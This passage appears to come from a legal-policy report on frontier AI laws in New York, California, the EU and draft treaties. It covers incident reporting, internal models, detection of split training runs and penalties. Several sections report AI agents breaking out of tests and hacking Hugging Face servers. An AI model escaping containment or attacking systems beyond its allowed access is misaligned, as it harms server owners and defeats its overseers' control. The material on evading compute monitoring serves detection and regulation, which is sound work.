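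It would be hard to accuse a company of circumvention if it really moves its work abroad and gives up sales by keeping the model to itself. But it has not made the model less dangerous, as it would have by training a smaller one. An agent that escapes from a data centre in one country can attack a server in another within minutes.

### Three tests of connection

The New York State Legislature limited the RAISE Act to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. Any one of these connections is enough. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party, so the Act covers a Texas lab that sells access to customers in Manhattan, wherever it trained the model. If a few engineers worked on the model in a New York office, the lab would probably have developed it there "in part". The Act applies because of the model's connection to New York, wherever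 the incident occurs, so the state can require a report about an incident in Germany.

The Act doesn't define "operating". An agent running on a rented server in Albany operates in New York, but it is unclear whether an agent that breaks into that server from outside the state does. If the developer trained and used the model elsewhere, the break-in might be its only connection with New York. A company that sells AI can hardly avoid the state, but one that uses its model only internally may be able to do so just by keeping the relevant staff and servers elsewhere.

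California's SB 53 has no such clause and defines a frontier developer by what it has trained, regardless of where. California courts presume that a statute doesn't govern conduct outside the state unless the legislature clearly meant it to, so the law may be narrower than its wording suggests. It plainly covers labs based in California and probably covers outside labs that sell there. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the US Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from closely confined pigs, although most of the farms were in other states. A state can therefore probably set conditions on how models sold there are trained, even if the training happens elsewhere, but those conditions wouldn't reach a model that isn't sold in the state.

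The EU AI Act applies to providers that place a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that placing a model on the market means first making it available in the EU, for example as a download or cloud service. A developer can avoid the Act by keeping its model off that market. If the developer clearly excludes the EU and another company builds the model into a product sold there, the second company becomes the provider, according to the legal blog network LexBlog. The duties then fall on a company that may know little about how the model was trained.

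The table assumes a model above each law's compute threshold.

| What the developer does | New York | California | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains the model abroad and sells it in the jurisdiction | Covered | Probably covered | Covered |
| Develops the model in the jurisdiction and uses it only internally there | Covered | Covered | Disputed |
| Tests in the jurisdiction a model it plans to sell there | Covered | Covered | Must declare compute; incident reports disputed |
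| Develops and uses the model only elsewhere | Not covered | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |

### Does the EU Act reach unreleased models?

Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. But a provider must declare its compute once it knows that a model will cross the threshold, which is often before training starts. According to Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025), the Commission considers that a model's lifecycle and the provider's duties begin with the main pre-training run.

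One way to reconcile these rules is to make the duty to declare depend on the developer's plans. The Commission's FAQ describes notification for models "to be placed on the EU market", so a developer with no plan to sell there would have nothing to declare. But only the developer knows its plans, so a lab that says it hasn't decided where to launch could train for months without a declaration.

Whether the Act's incident-reporting duties cover unreleased models is more contentious. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese commentary, argues that the definitions of a model, a provider and market placement together postpone the duties until release, leaving a gap because legislators had finished models in mind. Hardwareluxx reports that experts cited by Euronews also doubted that the Act covered the summer's test incidents. A Commission official disagreed, saying that the Act could apply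 if a model broke out of a test and affected the EU market. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office sent its requests for information because it found the two companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

The case for applying the EU AI Act is stronger once a company's own staff start working with a model. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out both sides. The Act covers AI systems "put into service", including for the provider's own use, but mentions general-purpose models only when a provider places them on the market, which supports the company's case for exemption. But under recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Most useful internal deployments would meet that condition, because a company can do little with the weights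 alone. An internal coding agent, for example, also needs tools, permissions and an interface.

Pistillo adds that the opposite reading would have an odd result, because the Act would then cover internal systems built on weak, specialised models but not those built on the most capable ones.

But the same recital exempts a provider's own model if it is used only for internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. Much therefore depends on what counts as "essential". A model that summarises staff meetings is not essential to a product, but one that writes most of the code for a company's next commercial model could well be. The developer would decide this first, and outsiders might not know that the question had come up.

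A separate exception covers models built and used solely for scientific research. Pistillo reads it narrowly, borrowing EU chemicals law's distinction between laboratory experiments and product development. Under this reading, a small model trained to deceive so that researchers can study deception would qualify, but one used to improve a company's training methods would not.

Andrš (2026) likewise warns companies in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* not to assume that an in-house model is outside the Act. Even on the broad reading, the Act applies only if there is some link with the EU, such as European staff who use the system or its output. A lab that keeps the system and its output away from its European offices has a good argument that it does not have to report.

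### When a released model brings in an unreleased one

An internal OpenAI model, which the company said it did not intend to release, carried out most of the Hugging Face attack, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI released Sol on 9 July, after the incident had begun but before the agents compromised Hugging Face's systems.

In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, Herbosch argues that Sol's part in the incident was enough to make it reportable. The Act counts incidents that a model leads to "directly or indirectly", so the released model need not be the main cause. Once the incident is reportable, the provider must give the AI Office the "relevant information" about it, including the internal model's role. He also mentions a view that makes the release date less important, because a developer that plans to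 sell a model in the EU would have to follow the Act while still building it, although the authorities couldn't enforce the rules until the release.

The argument about relevant information is convincing, since a report that left out the main attacker would be nearly useless. But it works only because OpenAI tested the two models together. If OpenAI had tested the internal model alone, the incident would not have fallen under the Act, because no released model would have been involved. On the narrow reading, a company could use only unreleased models in its riskiest tests, perhaps for good engineering reasons, and not have to report incidents in them.

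Herbosch would extend reporting to models used only inside a company whenever they have a foreseeable and substantial impact in the EU, though he is unsure whether the current Act allows this. Such a rule would also solve much of the territorial problem, because it would depend on where the harm occurs rather than where the company trains or sells its models.

The state laws require reports about any frontier model, released or not, and New York's form includes a question about whether the incident involved internal use. But a model only counts as a frontier model if it used more than 10^26 operations, and LawAI notes that public information doesn't establish whether OpenAI's internal model did. LawAI recommends that California make frontier developers report incidents with any of their general-purpose models, whether released, internal or still in training.

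### What the internal-use summaries reveal

Internal models matter to drafters because they are often a company's best. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and Pistillo cites an estimate by the research nonprofit METR that in early 2026 internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones. Companies also use their models to help design and train the next generation, so a hidden fault in one could affect later models. Internal models have no customers who might notice strange behaviour, and the state laws require a transparency report only when a developer makes a model available to others.

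California and New York try to fill this gap by requiring large frontier developers to send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another agreed schedule in New York. New York keeps them confidential but lets its new office share them with other government bodies. California's law doesn't authorise such sharing, according to LawAI.

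The authority can learn from a summary which dangers the developer considered and what the developer concluded, but New York doesn't require the summary to include the model's name, its training compute or how long staff have used it. A developer could therefore report a low risk from its coding agents without revealing that they run on a model far stronger than anything it sells. Developers only have to summarise the assessments they carry out, so, as LawAI points out, a company can limit what California learns by assessing its risks less thoroughly. The company's safety framework must also cover internal use, but the company writes the framework itself.

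The revenue test creates another gap. Only large developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue, have to send summaries. An independent lab that is funded by investors and sells nothing could train a model using far more than 10^26 operations and never send a summary, even though it uses the model only internally.

LawAI would replace the summaries with quarterly reports on each category of catastrophic risk and on automated AI research. Developers would have to include any finding that a model had reached, or was likely to reach, a dangerous capability, and send an update within 24 hours if a risk rose substantially above the level last reported. Companies would find it harder to comply by reporting nothing, because the reports would be due even if they had assessed nothing.

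### Draft treaties that would register chips and training

If enough countries adopted the same duty, a company would gain little by moving its training abroad. Two draft treaties contain such duties, though mainly to enforce a ban.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes that states prohibit civilian and military AI systems above 10^24 operations and regulate those above 10^21. States would report the amount and location of "large concentrations" of advanced chips to international authorities. The reporting system would have to make it possible to detect secret sites as well as check declared ones, but the draft leaves the inspection rules and the agency to later negotiations. It also doesn't define a large concentration or forbid splitting one up.

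*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* was written by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, and appears on the companion website to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The treaty would give states 120 days to register every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register would list locations, quantities, connections and, where available, serial numbers. States would update it at least every 90 days.

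States would also have to report each training run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations before it began, including its code and estimated compute. An international agency could refuse permission, but the run would count as approved if the agency did not respond within 30 days. The draft bans larger runs.

The draft's rules against evasion are more thorough than those in any AI statute. States may not "disaggregate, conceal, or otherwise reassign" chips to avoid registration, or rotate small stockpiles among sites to defeat monitoring. Chips count together if they are in the same place, share a fast connection or work on the same task. Broken chips count as working until the agency certifies their destruction. If someone exceeds the training limits without permission, the draft presumes an aim to build superintelligence, so nobody has to prove a motive. These duties bind states, which must control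 companies on their territory. The draft also protects whistleblowers who expose cheating by states or companies, and offers them asylum.

A cluster at the 16-chip limit, running at 40% of its peak speed, would need about five years to reach the banned level of 10^24 operations. But it would reach 10^22 in about 18 days, so an unregistered cluster could complete a run that its government should have reported. A hundred such clusters, costing some $50 million in all, could together reach 10^24 in the same 18 days if they worked as efficiently as one. The draft would count them as a single cluster, but inspectors would first have to find them. This is probably one reason the draft also restricts research into training across scattered sites.

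Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give MIRI's reasons in more detail in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable, and estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They argue that states that distrust each other will pause only if they can verify that others have paused too. Chips are suited to verification because they are expensive and specialised, and frontier training needs thousands of them.

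The agreement would be difficult to carry out. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for it doesn't exist and that better training methods could weaken it. Some models released by 2025 had already exceeded its proposed limit, which is a hundredth of the American reporting threshold.

Sovereignty is at least as great an obstacle. Under MIRI's annotated draft, a country would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. As a last resort, states could sabotage or bomb data centres, even in countries that never joined. The draft invokes the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but many governments accept that right only in response to an actual or imminent armed attack. The draft also cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose 193 members accept international inspections. But no member requested a surprise "challenge inspection" in the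 convention's first 25 years, so the convention offers little evidence that such inspections work in a real dispute.

The system would also be intrusive. The agency would see training code and monitor what chips were doing, and it could track some researchers. Scher and colleagues concede that verification might leak secrets and that the agreement could enable authoritarian rule, although they think the present course is riskier in that respect.

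Much of this follows from the ban. A treaty that required only a register of large clusters and advance notice of large training runs could do without code inspections and military strikes. MIRI acknowledges in its annotated draft that governments might prefer smaller steps, but advises against them. A register would help a national authority discover that a company was using an undeclared cluster abroad. But countries outside the treaty could still host the work, and some might advertise that they would not ask about it.

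## How is circumvention detected, proved and punished?

An authority can demand a declaration for a training run only if it knows about the run. Secret clusters abroad are hard to find, and domestic runs can also go unnoticed because none of the American AI laws requires data centres to report what their customers train. In January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed only two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI. Other companies might have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model by then, but outsiders couldn't check.

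California's legislators partly anticipated this in SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces in full. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and must consider whether anyone other than the developer can verify that a company or model is covered.

### Adding up a customer's workloads

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose to find divided training projects in the records of cloud providers. Their design rests on five assumptions:

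- fewer than ten providers are able to host frontier training;
- providers can record how much computation a job uses, how long it lasts and how much data moves between machines, without reading the customer's code;
- providers know who their customers are;
- providers share information about large jobs with each other or with a regulator;
- a developer wants to finish a new model within about 18 months.

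The fourth assumption is the furthest from reality. Seferis and Fist say that providers share such information only in part, and that the obstacle is more political than technical because several countries would have to cooperate. Under the fifth, they count the method as a success if a developer can avoid notice only by taking three years or longer, because the rest of the field will have moved on by then.

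The method has two steps. A provider first screens each job by its total computation, its computation per second and the speed of the connections between its machines. If a job exceeds the thresholds for all three, or the customer declares it as training, the provider records it as training. If it exceeds only one or two, the provider records it as possible training. Seferis and Fist suggest a total computation threshold of 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the American threshold, so that the parts of a divided project remain visible.

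The second step adds up each customer's recorded jobs, combining those that ran one after another and those that ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data. For example, a customer might run four jobs of 4 × 10^25 operations in one year, each with a different provider. No job reaches 10^26, but the total is 1.6 × 10^26, so the method marks the customer for inspection.

Seferis and Fist point out that a customer who disguises training as something else can only add activity to the job, not remove the computation that training needs. The job's totals will therefore be at least as high as they would be without the disguise.

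This caution causes false alarms, because a high rate of computation is enough to flag a customer even if the total is small. Spreading 10^26 operations over three years takes about 10^18 operations a second, which requires about 2,600 chips running at 40% of a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second. A customer that rents 10,000 such chips for a week would compute at almost four times that rate but perform only 2.4 × 10^24 operations in total. Seferis and Fist prefer unnecessary inspections to missed training runs. That preference is defensible while few customers rent chips on this scale, but the number is growing.

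The paper does not test the method on real or simulated workloads, and it notes that the public datasets of cloud jobs don't represent frontier training. It argues that detection should work, but nobody yet knows how often the method would fail.

The method is weakest against training spread over distant sites. Normally the sites would have to exchange enormous amounts of data, which a provider can see. Seferis and Fist cite experiments from 2023 and 2024 that reduced this traffic about 500-fold, but with models of at most a billion parameters and four groups of eight chips. They argue that even a thousandfold reduction would leave a visible, regular pattern in frontier-scale training. They concede that the method would fail if the sites could train almost independently and merge their results at the end.

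The experiments have grown since. In November 2024 Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-1, a model with ten billion parameters that it had trained on a trillion tokens using computers on three continents. By the usual formula, the training took about 6 × 10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of the American threshold. INTELLECT-1 doesn't refute Seferis and Fist, but a regulator shouldn't treat their evidence on this point as conclusive.

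The method adds up jobs by customer, so it could miss circumvention that splits jobs between two sister companies. The identity data that Seferis and Fist list, such as names, billing addresses and payment cards, show who holds an account but not who owns the account holder. To link the two companies, providers would also have to record owners, or the regulator would have to match the accounts with company registers.

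Many large developers also train in their own data centres, where no independent provider keeps the records. The law would have to put the same duty on anyone who operates a large cluster, and these developers would then be reporting on themselves.

Reinforcement learning is hard to distinguish from serving customers, because a model generating attempts at tasks looks a lot like one answering requests. The method would record both a large reinforcement learning job and a popular chatbot as possible training, so an inspector would need information from inside the company to tell them apart.

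California's vetoed SB 1047 would have supplied part of what Seferis and Fist need. It would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model, and to assess whether those customers intended to train one. SB 53 does not include these requirements.

### Records, auditors and employees

A flagged customer may have done nothing wrong, so an inspector next needs to know what the jobs were for, who paid for them and where the model weights went. The company has this information if it kept the records.

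The state laws require little record-keeping. If a developer removes sensitive passages from a document that California or New York requires it to publish, it must keep the full version for five years. Neither law requires it to keep records of its training runs or of what its agents did, so it could delete those logs without violating these retention rules, unless it committed to keeping them in its own safety framework.

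European law goes further by requiring providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for the AI Office that includes the computation used in training. This gives an authority a figure to check, but not the raw logs behind it.

The FRONTIER Act in the U.S. House of Representatives relies more on auditors. A large developer would have to hire an outside auditor every year and give it access to all the records, staff and systems it reasonably needs. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee couldn't depend on the result. The developer would keep the full audit report for as long as it has a frontier model deployed, plus five years.

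These auditors would be better at catching hidden incidents than hidden models. They would check whether the developer follows its own safety framework, which has to cover how the company identifies incidents, so they might discover an unreported one. But they would not recount training compute, and a company that claims to be below the threshold would have no auditor.

The bill is also inconsistent about who may read the results. The Under Secretary of Commerce would receive the unredacted audit report, but the Attorney General, who would have to bring the case, would be entitled only to a redacted copy. Very large developers would also need a licensed assessor to report at least every six months, and both officials could see that report unredacted, along with the supporting material. The sponsors could easily extend the same access to all audit reports.

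Employees can reveal what records don't show, such as why a manager divided a project. California protects any employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the company violated SB 53 and tells a government agency or a superior. LawAI points out that this protection covers employees who disclose the company's failure to report an incident. "Covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, are also protected when they warn of a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if no law has been broken.

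A large developer must give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it and share the disclosures with its directors every quarter. LawAI points out that employees can use the channel if they act in good faith, but are protected against retaliation only if they had reasonable cause, which is harder to show. An employee who used the channel correctly could therefore be identified, face retaliation and still lose a lawsuit over it.

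Contractors have no protection under these rules, although AI companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. It is also unclear who counts as a "covered employee", so much of the staff cannot be sure they are protected. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the narrow eligibility to late amendments.

The broad protection has a further gap for circumvention, because it depends on a violation of law or at least a reasonable belief in one. The law may well allow two sister companies in California to divide a project, so an engineer who reports this to the Attorney General takes a bigger risk than one who reports a missed deadline. A clear ban on dividing projects would also protect the people most likely to report it.

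The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower. A lawsuit by the employee is a more serious threat, since a court can award damages and legal fees and order the company to stop retaliating. New York's general whistleblower law is broader and covers contractors. The FRONTIER Act as introduced has no whistleblower section.

None of these texts offers whistleblowers a reward. American vehicle-safety law does, and in 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) paid more than $24 million to a former Hyundai engineer who had revealed safety defects. Such rewards are 10% to 30% of the penalties collected and are available only if those penalties exceed $1 million. Under the same formula, a single violation of SB 53 could never earn a reward, because SB 53 caps the penalty for each violation at $1 million.

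### Making a company explain itself

Unless someone volunteers evidence, an authority needs the power to demand it. The European Commission can require a provider of a general-purpose model to hand over documents and information, and it can examine the model. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power under SB 53. The state's Attorney General can issue subpoenas under general law, but first needs some reason to investigate.

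Observers disagree about how much verification SB 53 provides. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, presents the law as a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies can check their claims. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objects that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. ARI has the better case on the statute's wording, since the power to receive a report does not include the power to check it. Ziosi also concludes that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government gets enough information on serious incidents.

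Documents may still not show why a company arranged its work as it did. A legal presumption can help by letting the authority prove a pattern visible from outside and leaving the company to rebut the conclusion the law draws from it. For example, if one affiliate continued training from another's weights and their combined training used more than 10^26 operations, the law could presume a single project.

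SB 53 already shifts the burden of proof in this way for whistleblowers. An employee dismissed after a protected report has to show that the report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. Legislators chose this rule because the employer controls the evidence about its own reasons. A company that divided a training project also controls the evidence about why it did so.

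The objection is that honest companies will match the pattern too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies carry out 200 large projects between affiliates and divide ten of them to avoid a declaration. If the pattern matches 90% of those ten and 10% of the others, it flags nine evasive projects and 19 innocent ones, so about two-thirds of the companies called on to explain themselves would have done nothing wrong.

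This is tolerable if the presumption only requires a company to file a declaration or explain why none is due, because 19 innocent companies then lose some days of work. If the presumption also establishes a purpose of evasion, they face a fine for something they didn't do.

Courts also treat presumptions differently in civil and criminal cases. In American civil cases, a presumption is generally constitutional if the fact proved is rationally connected to the fact presumed. In criminal cases, the Supreme Court held in *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979) that a jury may not be told to presume the accused's intent. The European Court of Human Rights was more permissive in *Salabiaku v. France* (1988), which concerned a traveller who had collected a trunk containing cannabis. It accepted presumptions in criminal law if they stay within reasonable limits and the accused can still mount a defence.

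It is therefore sound to presume a single project when applying the duty to file, but when a penalty requires intent, the same pattern should only be evidence that a court may weigh with everything else.

Missing logs need a similar rule. Under the federal rules for civil lawsuits, a judge may tell the jury to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the party that lost them, but only if that party intended to deprive the other side of them. An AI law could go further and require a company that had a clear duty to keep a particular log to show that no reportable incident occurred during the missing period. The law would have to establish the retention duty first, because this requirement would be unfair to a company that had never been told what to keep. It would also be unfair to a company whose storage failed despite reasonable care.

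### What silence costs

New York's RAISE Act sets a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. California's SB 53 sets a maximum of $1 million per violation. A company that conceals three incidents thus faces up to $7 million in New York and $3 million in California. Legislators had cut SB 53's maximum from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

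Every frontier developer must report incidents, but only large developers face these fines. A well-funded laboratory that sells little could therefore ignore the reporting duty without risking them. Because the RAISE Act leaves other remedies intact, New York's Attorney General might seek a court order against the laboratory under a general law against persistent illegality in business, but a single missed report is hard to call persistent. The simplest fix would be to delete the word "large" from the penalty section and set a lower maximum fine for small companies.

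The maximum state fines also don't grow with time. A large developer that is a day late and one that is a year late have each committed one violation, though a court can take the severity into account.

The FRONTIER Act would apply to all frontier developers and treat each day a violation continues as a separate violation, with a maximum penalty of $1 million a day. If the bill had been in force and had covered the Medicare incident in Australia, OpenAI's notice would have been 27 days late, and the maximum penalty would have been $27 million. New York could have sought at most $1 million for a first violation.

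Daily fines encourage a company to report an incident quickly, but they can discourage it from reporting an old one. If the deadline ran from the time an employee first knew, a company that discovered a year-old incident in its records would face a fine of up to $365 million and might decide to say nothing. A safe harbour for companies that find and report their own old failures would help.

Failing to file the annual or biennial disclosure statement carries a smaller penalty. New York can charge $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a year, while the federal bill sets $10,000 a day. Violating an emergency order under the bill could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

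Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for an intentional or negligent breach. Such breaches include failing to submit a compute declaration or to report a serious incident. The Commission can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the market.

Article 99 covers other AI systems, and national authorities apply it. Its maximum fines are 7% of turnover or €35 million for prohibited practices, 3% or €15 million for breaches of listed duties, and 1% or €7.5 million for giving authorities incorrect or misleading information in response to a request. The higher figure in each pair applies to most companies, and the lower to small ones. The list of duties in the 3% category doesn't include Article 73, which requires incident reports about high-risk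 systems, but it does include the duty to run a quality management system, which must have a procedure for those reports. A company without such a procedure clearly falls in the 3% category, but the fine for a company that has a good procedure and ignores it once may depend on national law.

The table compares the maximum fines for one unreported incident with the annual revenue of two hypothetical developers. One is just large enough for the state penalties to apply, and the other has $50 billion in revenue, about as much as the largest AI companies.

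| Rule | Maximum fine | Share of $500 million | Share of $50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | 0.2% | 0.002% |
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | 0.2% | 0.002% |
| RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | 0.6% | 0.006% |
| FRONTIER Act, 30 days late | $30 million | 6% | 0.06% |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | 3% of turnover or €15 million | Slightly over 3% | 3% |

The larger developer earns $1 million in under 11 minutes, so a state fine matters to it mainly as a public finding that it broke the law. That finding may still hurt the developer if customers and investors care.

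Whether a fine deters also depends on the chance of detection. If disclosing an incident would cost a developer a $20 million contract and the authority discovers one in four concealed incidents, California's maximum amounts to an expected fine of $250,000. The fine would have to exceed $80 million to outweigh the contract. The FRONTIER Act's maximum would reach that level after 80 days, and the European maximum for the larger developer is $1.5 billion. Better detection has the same effect as a higher fine, without raising the penalty for an honest mistake.

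### Three cases of missing reports

On 2 October 2023 a car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car struck her, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. A standing order from NHTSA required Cruise to report the crash within a day and update the report after ten days. Cruise omitted the dragging from both reports.

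NHTSA treated the omission as a breach of its reporting order. In a September 2024 consent order, Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million and accept closer supervision for at least two years. Federal prosecutors separately charged the company with providing a false record to influence a federal investigation. Cruise admitted this in November 2024 and paid a $500,000 fine. The prosecutors agreed to drop the charge after three years if Cruise met their conditions.

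The evidence of intent was less clear than that outcome suggests. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day, but concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead. Staff had tried to show officials the full video, expecting it to make the dragging clear without further explanation, but a poor internet connection interfered. Ten months later Cruise accepted the prosecutors' account. The case ended in an agreement, so no jury decided between the two accounts.

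California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another agency, although Cruise maintained it had shown the department the whole video. Either way, contact between regulators helped reveal the omission. New York's new office may pass incident reports to other authorities, and would be wise to do so routinely.

The fines were small for a company in which General Motors had invested billions. California hurt Cruise far more by suspending its driverless permit three weeks after the crash. The state AI laws create no permit that a regulator could suspend. New York forbids large developers from operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement, but the Act's specified penalty is $1,000 a day.

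In August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla's reporting under the same order, after finding numerous reports of crashes that had happened several months earlier or more. Most of the reports were due within one or five days of Tesla learning of the crash. Tesla had sent many of them in a single batch and the rest over time. It blamed a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

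NHTSA set out to find the cause and extent of the delays, whether any reports were still missing and whether those it had were complete. The notice opening the audit did not charge Tesla with a violation, allege intent or impose a penalty. Tesla's explanation may well be true, but it isn't a complete defence under a rule with a fixed deadline. The possible fine under the order was about $28,000 per violation per day at the time, so one report filed 90 days late could cost about $2.5 million, more than New York's maximum for a large AI developer's first violation.

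This kind of audit suits AI incident reports. The regulator compares the date of each event with the date of the report and asks the company to explain any delay, without having to accuse anyone of lying. But the audit works only if the regulator eventually receives the reports or can obtain the underlying records.

The third case ended in the conviction of an individual, Joseph Sullivan. He was Uber's chief security officer and helped the company respond to an FTC inquiry into its data security. In November 2016, ten days after he testified to the FTC, hackers told him they had stolen Uber's data, including records of about 57 million users. Sullivan arranged for Uber to pay them $100,000 through a programme that rewards researchers for finding flaws. The hackers signed confidentiality agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data.

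Prosecutors charged him with obstructing the FTC's proceeding and with misprision of a felony, the crime of knowing about a felony and actively concealing it. They proved his intent largely from his actions. He had told staff to keep the matter secret, had not informed the Uber lawyers dealing with the FTC, and had removed important details from a summary for the company's new chief executive. The false agreements were especially damaging because they created a record that contradicted what he knew.

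Sullivan argued that the payment was legitimate and that one of Uber's lawyers had approved his approach. A jury convicted him on both counts in October 2022. Prosecutors asked for 15 months in prison, but the judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025.

These charges would only partly fit AI cases. The obstruction charge against Sullivan required a pending federal proceeding, and a developer that conceals its first incident may not be under investigation. Misprision requires that someone committed a felony, and there may be no felony when an AI agent breaks into a server without anyone intending it. The charge against Cruise covers matters before federal agencies, so it wouldn't apply to a false report sent only to a state office. New York has its own crime of knowingly filing a false document with a public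 office, but it doesn't cover a company that files nothing.

Sullivan's case also shows why personal liability matters. A $1 million fine is trivial for a large company, but a criminal record is serious for the person who decides whether to report. Personal liability could also make security staff scapegoats for decisions made above them, or drive them out of the profession. Restricting it to deliberate concealment, such as Sullivan's, reduces that risk.

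### Enforcement of the AI laws so far

By early December 2026, neither California's Attorney General nor the European Commission had publicly announced a penalty for failing to report an AI incident. California's law had been in force for eleven months, but its most prominent test, the attack on Hugging Face, led to no case (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

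SB 53 also makes a large developer liable for breaking its own safety framework. In February, the watchdog group The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had done this by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the framework required. OpenAI denied a violation and said that the framework's wording was ambiguous. An Attorney General who sues over a framework can expect that defence, since companies write their own frameworks.

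The EU's AI Office had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic but had not found a violation by October. The Commission could fine providers of general-purpose models only from 2 August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack. A provider could therefore argue that a fine for its conduct in July would be retroactive, even though the reporting duty was a year old.

The lack of penalties could mean that companies are complying, that the definitions cover very little or that the authorities are not finding violations. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher and a lead author of the expert report behind SB 53, told CalMatters in December 2025 that the law's effect would depend heavily on the agencies enforcing it and their resources. Of the 13 companies his group had recently studied, only three regularly reported incidents.

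Outsiders can't yet tell which explanation is right, because California exempts incident reports and covered employees' reports from public records requests. The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised totals of incident reports every year from 2027, and the Attorney General must do the same for reports from covered employees. If employees report many violations and companies report few incidents, that would be the first public sign that companies are withholding reports. New York's first annual report is due in January 2028.

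## How would a complete clause read, and how would it decide hard cases?

New York has opened a filing portal to prepare for enforcing its RAISE Act, and its Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state can also act against large developers that don't register, though a spokesperson declined to explain how. But the new unit would have no rule against circumvention to cite if it found that two companies had split a training project to stay outside the Act.

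The shortest such rule, "no person shall circumvent this Act", would fail in practice, even though it seems to leave no gaps.

### What goes wrong with a one-line ban

Suppose a company stops training a model at 9 × 10^25 operations to save money, and a manager emails a colleague that at least they won't have to file anything. The one-line ban doesn't define "circumvent", so it's unclear whether the email is evidence of a violation.

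The words "this Act" and "person" also cause problems. "This Act" covers every duty in the law, which in the RAISE Act includes the developer's duty to publish which languages a model supports. "Person" covers the cloud provider and the lawyer as well as the developer, but the clause doesn't specify what they would have to know to violate it.

The ban's worst defect is that it doesn't make anyone file. If two sister companies split a project, a court might punish them, but the regulator still wouldn't have a declaration.

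The Office of the Parliamentary Counsel's *Drafting guidance* (2024), written for the lawyers who draft British government bills, recommends precise and concrete words over vague and abstract ones. American drafters have a further reason to follow that advice if a ban carries criminal penalties, because the Supreme Court may read the ban narrowly. The Congressional Research Service's *The Supreme Court's Narrow Construction of Federal Criminal Laws* describes a run of cases in which the Court read federal criminal laws that way.

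Adding examples to the clause, as in "no person shall divide a training run, falsify a compute record or otherwise circumvent this Act", could narrow what it prohibits. The U.S. Supreme Court (2024) read a federal obstruction law this way in *Fischer v. United States*. The law punishes anyone who corruptly destroys, alters or hides a record to keep it out of an official proceeding, and then anyone who "otherwise obstructs" such a proceeding. Prosecutors used the second part against a man who had entered the Capitol on 6 January 2021. The court held that the examples limit the general words, so prosecutors had to show that he had impaired, or tried to impair, records or other things used in the proceeding.

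Courts narrow general terms using two related principles. A word takes some of its meaning from its neighbours, and a general term at the end of a list usually covers only things similar to the items before it. Both examples in the repaired ban concern compute, so a court could decide that "otherwise circumvent" doesn't cover managers who stop staff from investigating an incident.

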